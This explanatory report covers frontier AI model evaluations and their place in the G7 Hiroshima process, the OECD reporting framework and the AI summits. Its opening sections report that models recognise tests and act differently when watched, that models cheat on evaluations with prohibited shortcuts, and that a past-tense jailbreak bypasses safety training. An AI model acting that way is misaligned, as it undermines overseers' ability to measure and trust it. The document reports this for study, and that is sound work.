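# Frontier AI model evaluations in the G7 Hiroshima process and other multilateral forums

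## What frontier model evaluations are and how governments use them

A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. Evaluators use it to find out what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Developers test their own models, and since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies that also test them, mainly for abilities that affect national security, such as hacking or helping with biological and chemical weapons. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

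Testing became a subject for diplomacy because few countries build these models but nearly all use them. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2%, according to figures reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Other governments can usually learn about a model before its release only if a foreign company lets them test it or another government shares its findings.

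### What the tests consist of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with automatic grading. Some questions are multiple-choice. Others are open-ended, and a second AI model grades the answers against a rubric. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and every model gets the same questions, so they are well suited to comparing models. However, once the leading models all score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Bengio and colleagues also note that a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, without having the skill being tested.

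Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. A team tries different attacks and adapts them to the model's responses. Simple attacks sometimes work; researchers have bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Red-teaming can find faults that any fixed list of questions would miss. But two teams may get different results on the same model, because the results depend heavily on who is on the team, their instructions and how many attempts they make.

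Other tests run the model as an agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line and works through many steps without a person directing each one. The evaluator places the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and records how much of the task it completes.

Tests of safeguards measure how well a developer's refusals, filters and monitoring withstand attempts to bypass them. Red-teamers do much of this work. In a test of raw ability, a refusal would hide a skill that a determined attacker might still reach. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

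Evaluators also study propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research, and read the transcripts for signs of sabotage.

### One test from design to judgement

In April 2026 AISI published the results of a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. AISI tested the model on its existing set of "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each puzzle tests a single skill, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

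AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and let it make ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number is the usual measure of how much computing it has used.

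AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model achieved a complete takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 out of 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Because ten attempts is a small sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

Evaluators still have to judge what a score means. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it initial access. It declined to say the same of well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model's 30% success rate is alarming for an unmonitored network, where an attacker can run the model again after a failure, but on a monitored network the first failed attempt might give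 the attacker away.

### Limits of the evidence

Scores depend heavily on the tools and effort that the evaluator gives the model. AISI measures cyber ability partly by a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the leading models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget per task increases from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tight budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for security. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound on the model's ability. Larger budgets do not help on every task, and on a healthcare benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget. In cyber evaluations, however, two institutes with different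 budgets could report quite different abilities for the same model.

A model may have an ability that a test fails to find. In April Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. AISI then received a later version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The later version also took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. Chance could explain that rise in samples this small, but it is a less likely explanation for the first completion of Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had managed. A pre-release test therefore covers only one version of a model, and the developer may go on training it. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that when red-teaming identifies no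 risks, this does not imply that the risks are low. In the sabotage study, Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but added that they might not catch a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident of escaping notice.

The hardest problem at present is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of test sessions from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Models also mention unprompted that they may be in a test. In the sabotage study, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5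 did so in 36.3%.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI staff recreated a cyber incident in simulation, models that suspected a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) generally held back from attacking. Part of the analysis left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason. Better simulations help up to a point. Souly and colleagues built test sessions of ordinary coding work that the best model could tell from real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing would give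 50%, but the sabotage scenarios remained easier to spot.

Evaluation scores can also be too high. Every model that AISI checked for cheating sometimes tried prohibited shortcuts, such as searching the internet for the solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how such shortcuts can inflate a score unless someone reads the transcripts.

### Five uses of a result

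Governments most often use evaluations to advise developers before a model is released. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST describes the intended effect as "voluntary product improvements", meaning that CAISI reports a weakness and the company decides what to do about it. Specialists from other parts of the US government can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified settings.

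Governments also use results to prepare their own defences. AISI passes its cyber findings to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a version of their own research platform for configuration errors, and fixed several real ones. It also helps defenders to know how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the frontier. AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since found it narrower, which leaves less time between a worrying test result and almost anyone having access to that capability. Test results can also guide government purchasing, and NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the US government's procurement agency for that purpose.

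A much stronger use of evaluations is to decide whether a model can be released or exported to foreign customers. This takes legal power, which most government evaluators lack. AISI cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or stop a release that it considers unsafe. These limits are central to the criticism of AISI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, August 2026). In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, as a last resort, restrict it or take it off the EU market. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a date noted in advance by BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank commentary on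 the review of the same name.

States can compare findings, so one institute can catch another's mistakes and a country with few testers can draw on the work of a country with many. The comparison means little unless both sides grade answers by the same criteria and disclose the budget and tools they gave the model. Comparison can also serve rivalry. CAISI's agreements are meant partly to inform the US government about the state of international AI competition, and in April 2026 CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

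The remaining use is verification, in which someone other than the party that made a commitment checks whether it is being kept. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several of these frameworks contain promises of the form "if a model reaches this level of dangerous ability, we will add these protections". An outside test can show that a model has crossed such a capability threshold, or that the promised protections fail. For the reasons above, it is much worse at showing that a model has not crossed a threshold, which makes it harder to confirm that a company has kept its promise. Bengio and colleagues also write that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

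### The forums and the promises they produce

Five sets of international bodies deal with these tests. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no charter or secretariat, and its presidency passes to a different member each year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, founded by treaty, with a permanent staff in Paris. The AI summits are meetings of governments and companies that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

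The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links government evaluators from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was formed in November 2024, works on shared methods and has issued *Best Practice* guidance on them. Some members describe its purpose differently. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) emphasizes comparable tests and public trust, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that US participation should reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. At the United Nations, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and all member states can discuss it in the Global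 Dialogue on AI Governance.

These forums mostly produce voluntary commitments, which are public promises by states or companies that create no legal duty under international law. A state or company that breaks one may lose trust or access to a partner's information. The advantage of voluntary commitments is speed, because ministers or executives can agree on a text in weeks. Companies can also sign them alongside governments.

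A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. It binds only the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it after signature, which can take years. Treaties do not normally bind companies directly, so a state that accepted a treaty duty to have frontier models tested would still need domestic law, or some other means of compelling its developers, to get access to the models. Whether a commitment is binding is also separate from whether anyone can verify it, since a treaty may not provide for inspections and a company may let outside testers check that it is keeping a voluntary promise.

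Understanding a testing arrangement requires knowing who tests the model, who grants access to it, who sees the results and what follows from them, as well as the name of the forum and the legal status of the text. AISI tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic granted access by choice. The public saw a summary of the scores. The results led to advice to British organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, but to no legal duty for Anthropic. Companies can also withhold access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September 2026 that AISI would not get the two firms' newest models.

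## The Hiroshima AI Process: a code of conduct and company reports

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process, a programme on advanced AI, at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. It has produced guiding principles, a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and a questionnaire in which companies publish how they apply the code. No government tests models as part of the process, but a developer that follows the code tests its models before release, has independent outsiders test them too, and publishes the results.

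G7 leaders announced the principles and the code together on 30 October 2023, as the National Law Review reported. The code repeats the 11 short principles as "actions" and adds detail under each. On 1 December, the G7's digital ministers endorsed a larger package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The package's main components are the code and a set of guiding principles for all AI actors, including organisations that only deploy or use AI, according to *Documents of Achievement* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

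The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations follow it. The G7 has no staff of its own, so in 2024, under Italy's presidency, it gave the job to the OECD. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) traces the request to a declaration that G7 ministers made in Trento in March 2024. A task force of 17 organisations, which the OECD says included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, helped to shape the questionnaire. Several companies therefore had a say in the questions they would have to answer. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in a pilot between 19 July and 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase*. The OECD opened the finished Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025.

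### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". It sets no computing power or capability threshold for these systems, so each developer decides whether the code applies to it. Four of the code's 11 actions cover testing, incidents and the sharing of results.

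Under Action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a model's life, using both internal and independent external testing methods, such as red-teaming. They should test in secure environments and at several points in development, particularly before release, and document the tests. The G7 also lists risks for them to consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also covers bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, which government evaluators concerned with national security mostly leave to others.

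Action 1 leaves much to the developer's discretion. The G7 does not define "independent", so a contractor that the developer chooses and pays might qualify. It does not mention government evaluators, and it sets no capability threshold and no minimum access or time for outside testers. A developer that finds a dangerous ability should apply "appropriate mitigation", but the developer decides what is appropriate. Elsewhere in the code, the G7 calls some uses of AI unacceptable, including any that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it does not specify who judges whether a risk is substantial.

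Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and fix what they find. The G7 encourages them to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for example through bounty programmes, and to keep records of reported incidents. Action 2 sets no deadline for fixes and does not require developers to tell a regulator about them.

Action 3 is the most concrete of the four. Developers should publish a transparency report for every "new significant release", with details of their safety and security evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of red-teaming. But developers decide which releases are significant and how much detail to give, and they can publish the report after the model is in use. A powerful model that a company uses only internally would probably not need a report, because the company has not released it.

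Under Action 4, developers should share safety information with one another and with governments, civil society and academia. This includes evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also share it with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. The G7 does not define an incident, name an authority to receive reports or set a time limit. A company could share its findings with a few competitors but no government and still argue that it had followed the code.

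Two other actions relate to evaluation. Action 5 covers risk management policies, which developers should disclose. Under Action 10, the G7 encourages developers to help write technical standards, including standards for testing methods.

### The questionnaire and the OECD's checks

An organisation may report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or a country that has adopted the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. These conditions exclude companies from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study of the process and its first reports (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

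The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Some needed only a yes or no, but most were open-ended. OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* gives a completion time of about three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can gather the information.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains most of its questions on evaluation in the first three sections. A company describes how it tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development, whether it uses independent outside experts, and how test results affect what it does next. It also states which results it publishes and how it shares them with others, including governments. The OECD also asks whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks, whether it keeps records of its response to incidents, and how it informs other organisations and the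 public about them.

None of the questionnaire's 39 questions is specifically about testing by governments. A company may volunteer details of such testing, but it can answer every question without stating which public body tested a model, whether the test came before release, which version the testers received or what changed as a result.

Under the rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm only that an organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true, which the organisation itself attests. The OECD may ask for extra information that it will not publish. As a mild sanction, it may remove an organisation from its public list for failing to report for over a year, ignoring such requests, giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its own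 report. But because the OECD does not look for false statements, it would have to learn of them from a journalist, a researcher or a former employee. According to the disclaimer in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the site that holds all the reports, the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before it publishes them, and a listing does not certify that an organisation complies with the code.

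### What three developers wrote about government testing

The OECD published the first round of reports, from 19 organisations, in April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, along with several large Japanese technology companies and less obvious participants such as Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had pledged to take part. Twelve of them reported in the first round, and the other, Amazon, reported in October 2025.

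OpenAI gave the clearest account of government testing. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (now CAISI and AISI) as outside assessors that provide "an additional layer of validation for key risks". OpenAI says it signed voluntary agreements with both in August 2024, covering research, testing and evaluation. The report also names the private evaluators METR and Apollo Research and links to their findings on OpenAI's o1 model. The same answers do not describe what the government institutes tested or found, and OpenAI promises to report outside assessors' findings only "where possible and relevant".

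Google described the testing process in more detail but did not name the government involved. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that outside groups, including "a government body", tested Gemini 1.5 using their own methods. Some worked on it full-time and others for one or two days a week. Google's internal team and governance groups used the results to reduce risks and improve the company's own evaluations. When the OECD asked how Google shares evaluation outcomes with others, including governments, the company cited working groups, published papers and an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but did not mention sending results to any government.

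Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains almost no information itself. Nearly every answer on testing directs the reader to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. The report names no government tester. Anthropic states that it publishes evaluation and red-teaming results with each model release, so the links may lead to far more information than the other two companies gave. However, the company can change its web pages at any time, so the same links may later lead to different answers.

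The length of a company's answer doesn't reliably show how much testing takes place. Anthropic named no government evaluator in 2025, but a year later it let AISI test Mythos Preview. All three companies answered the same questions, but none gave enough detail for an outsider to compare how much access each had granted to a government or what the government's findings had changed.

### How much the reports reveal

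The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It covers 20 reports, the original 19 and one submitted later. It describes the practices in the reports but does not test whether the companies carried them out. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Larger technology companies focus more on risks to society as a whole and have more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models have adopted capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Many organisations use adversarial testing. Several told the OECD that writing the report had clarified responsibilities among their technical, legal and executive teams.

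These findings are a useful survey of what companies say about themselves, but weaker evidence of safety. In the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of the first 19 reports, every participant claims to manage risks with several layers of safeguards, so readers cannot use that claim to tell careful developers from careless ones.

Bogen and colleagues, most of whom work at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States, carried out an independent study. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for developers, deployers and civil society groups. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the responses do not represent any wider population. The researchers criticize large developers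 fairly sharply, even though Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon Web Services.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and only one focused on specific models. A reader comparing two companies may therefore find that one describes its corporate policy and the other a particular product. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. About a third relied heavily on links to other sites.

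Bogen and colleagues also found that most answers were hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. These problems arose partly because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something. Frontier developers face the most public scrutiny and have the resources to write the fullest answers, but the researchers noticed that they sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to their own documents. Anthropic's report did both.

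Awareness of the framework was limited too. About half of the survey respondents had heard of it but did not know it in detail. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force had filed a report.

### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026 in Paris, where G7 digital ministers were meeting. Organisations from seven countries had tested a draft. Model developers, application developers and deployers now answer different sets of questions. The OECD also simplified the form, added questions on newer technology such as AI agents, and linked it to a catalogue of tools and metrics that organisations can cite. The main aim of the revision was to attract small and medium-sized firms.

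The separate questions for each role, which Bogen and colleagues had recommended, should make reports easier to compare. Version 2.0 also has more closed questions, according to *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, but the effect of this change is less certain. Closed answers are quick to write and easy to count. But "do you do this?" questions also produced the thin answers in the first round, and a frontier developer can tick a box for external testing whether a government spent two days or two months on its model. Bogen and colleagues had also asked for information on which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, but the OECD's list of key changes does not include this.

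More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. By the end of November, fewer than half of the pledging organisations had published a report. Nearly all of those that pledged in the first round had done so, but that group was smaller and consisted mostly of large companies. Nine of the 31 October reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had produced none in 2025. No organisation from Britain or Italy, both G7 members, has reported in either year, nor has any from China.

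The table lists leading developers on the OECD's site at the end of November 2026.

| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | October |
| Google | April | Probably October (one US entry has no name) |
| Microsoft | April | October |
| OpenAI | April | October |
| Amazon | October | None, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | None | October |
| Mistral AI | None | None, despite a pledge |
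| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

Meta and Mistral AI sat on the task force that helped shape the questionnaire, but neither has answered it. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025. That report is now past the twelve-month limit in the pilot rules, so the OECD could remove Amazon from the list of participants. xAI is absent from the list, but it has an agreement with CAISI on pre-release testing, which involves far more outside scrutiny than a questionnaire. A developer's absence from the list therefore does not mean that it refuses government testing.

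### What voluntary reporting is worth

The framework is open to criticism because companies write their own reports, the OECD does not check the content, and nothing happens to a company that describes weak practices or never reports at all. Bogen and colleagues, who support the framework overall, warn that both readers and companies may come to see it as a public relations exercise.

Its defenders reply first that the reports allow comparison. In its press release on version 2.0, the OECD (2026) describes them as "comparable information" that builds trust and spreads good practice. The first round does not support this very well, since the OECD concedes in its own summary that comparability was sometimes limited. Participants also strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that this would penalise honest companies and discourage others from taking part. This worry is reasonable, because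 a company that admits to a gap would look worse than one that hides it. But without a way to tell good reports from bad ones, a company gains little by having better practices than its competitors. Version 2.0 may help, and the OECD's next review, which will draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026, should give the first real evidence of whether it does.

A second defence is that taking part requires only a few hours' work, which a small firm can manage, and the number of reports has grown. But only about five of the 31 October reports come from companies that build models at or near the frontier. The others come from organisations such as RATP, the Paris transport operator, which mostly use or adapt models that others built. Their reports may help customers and suppliers, but they add almost nothing to what governments know about dangerous capabilities.

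The best argument for the framework is that it could support stronger rules later. The G7 wrote the code for the period "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". A government that wants to require reporting can start from questions that companies in several countries have already answered, and can see which ones got vague answers in the first round. Governments could also attach consequences to the reports without passing a law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers take good reports into account when choosing suppliers or partners.

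The OECD could make its questionnaire much more useful for government testing by also asking frontier developers which public bodies had tested each major model, whether they did so before release, and which version they received. A company could answer in minutes without revealing any sensitive results. If AISI or CAISI were willing to disclose which companies they had worked with, they could confirm or correct the answers, and the OECD could verify at least that part of each report.

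### The Friends Group and the Partners Community

Governments outside the G7 can support the process by joining the Friends Group. It had 66 members in March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Bogen and colleagues had counted 58 in January. Companies and international organisations can join the Partners Community, which helps Friends Group governments put the process into practice and encourages developers to file reports. Bogen and colleagues counted 27 organisations in it in January, and by March 2026 it had 38.

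The Friends Group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. Thirty-four members attended, nine of them represented by ministers, along with 32 partner organisations. At the meeting, the OECD announced the pilot of version 2.0, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people in poorer countries. An official from Singapore was among the four moderators of the working sessions.

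The meeting also produced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026, a set of measures on AI governance and the use of AI in society for the following year. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the measures as voluntary, and membership as support for the "spirit" of the process. A state that joins therefore takes on no legal duty to test models, set up a government evaluator or make its companies report. This is realistic for most members, since few have a frontier developer to regulate or the staff to test a model. Members gain regular contact with the OECD, Japan and the companies in the Partners Community, but no right to see a frontier model or anyone's test results.

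Membership did not guarantee that a country's companies could file a report. Kenya's government belongs to both the Friends Group and the international network of government evaluators, but Kenya was among the 13 countries whose companies could not file one when Bogen and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

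## The AI summits: company promises from Bletchley to New Delhi

On 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 published its code of conduct, the United Kingdom opened the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. The G7 had given governments no role in testing. At Bletchley, a group of governments and leading companies agreed to work together on testing new models, and six months later in Seoul companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. These are still the most specific safety promises of the summit series. The hosts of the next two summits, in Paris and New Delhi, gave more attention to spreading the benefits of AI.

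### Bletchley Park: a declaration and a testing agreement

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement with no legal force. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined a year later. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, whether deliberate or accidental. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments promised to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, testing tools and public-sector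 expertise. The declaration did not require governments to test models or companies to hand them over.

On the second day, a smaller group reached a separate agreement on testing. The group consisted of the EU, all seven G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, and companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not part of the group.

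The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models that companies develop in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely, and to work towards common testing methods. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (now AISI) as its contribution, and wanted it to be ready to assess the models due for release in 2024.

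The UK described this agreement in stronger terms than the text supports. In its summary of the summit, the UK Government (2023) wrote that the participants had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In the agreement, the companies only recognised the importance of collaborating on tests. They did not promise to give any government a model. The text sets no deadline, minimum level of access or penalty for refusing, and it gives the main role to the country where a developer is based. Most of the participating governments had few frontier developers, so they would have to rely on the United States to test American models and pass on the findings. AISI has since tested American models itself, but it needed each developer's consent.

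### What companies promised at Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. On its first day, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. The Chinese firms 01.AI and MiniMax and the American firms Magic and NVIDIA joined later. China's government, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the governments' declaration at Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

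The commitments are voluntary, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. A company that signs agrees to assess a frontier model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, give examples of situations that would cross the thresholds, and explain which safeguards will keep the risks below them. If no safeguards can do so, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

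This last promise goes well beyond the G7 code, under which a developer that finds a dangerous ability need only apply "appropriate mitigation". But the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The main protection against abuse is a requirement, in the notes to the text, that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that publishes thresholds too vague to check has therefore not fully kept its promise.

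The commitments give governments three roles, each qualified by "as appropriate". Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations, which may come from independent testers, their home government or other bodies that government approves. They should consult trusted parties, including their home government, when setting thresholds, and share with such parties details that are too sensitive to publish. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so co-hosting the summit gave the UK no special claim on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Companies must also explain publicly how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by stating that none do.

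Before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework showing how it kept these commitments. It could change its approach if it publicly explained why. The companies did not name anyone to check the frameworks or deal with missed deadlines. The UK Government announced the commitments in a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In it, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

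The next day, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Common thresholds would have made it much easier to compare companies and hold them to their promises.

### Who published a framework

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had published nothing. The remaining two had published documents on other subjects, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

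| Status at the end of 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The last row includes all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) makes the same point and counts eight of the 20 signatories, including IBM and Samsung, as having broken their promise.

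Signatories have made little further progress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on evidence up to June 2026, still lists Mistral AI and Z.ai as having signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so European officials may have a document that the public cannot read. Two other developers in the index, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments. However, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that 17 Chinese developers made similar promises at home in 2024.

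The record is better than it looks from these numbers, because most of the companies with the most capable models did publish. But a company could ignore the deadline for more than a year without any penalty from the governments that had announced its promise.

### How specific the thresholds are

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The test was deliberately demanding, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. But a framework that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have scored far higher without inventing anything new. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

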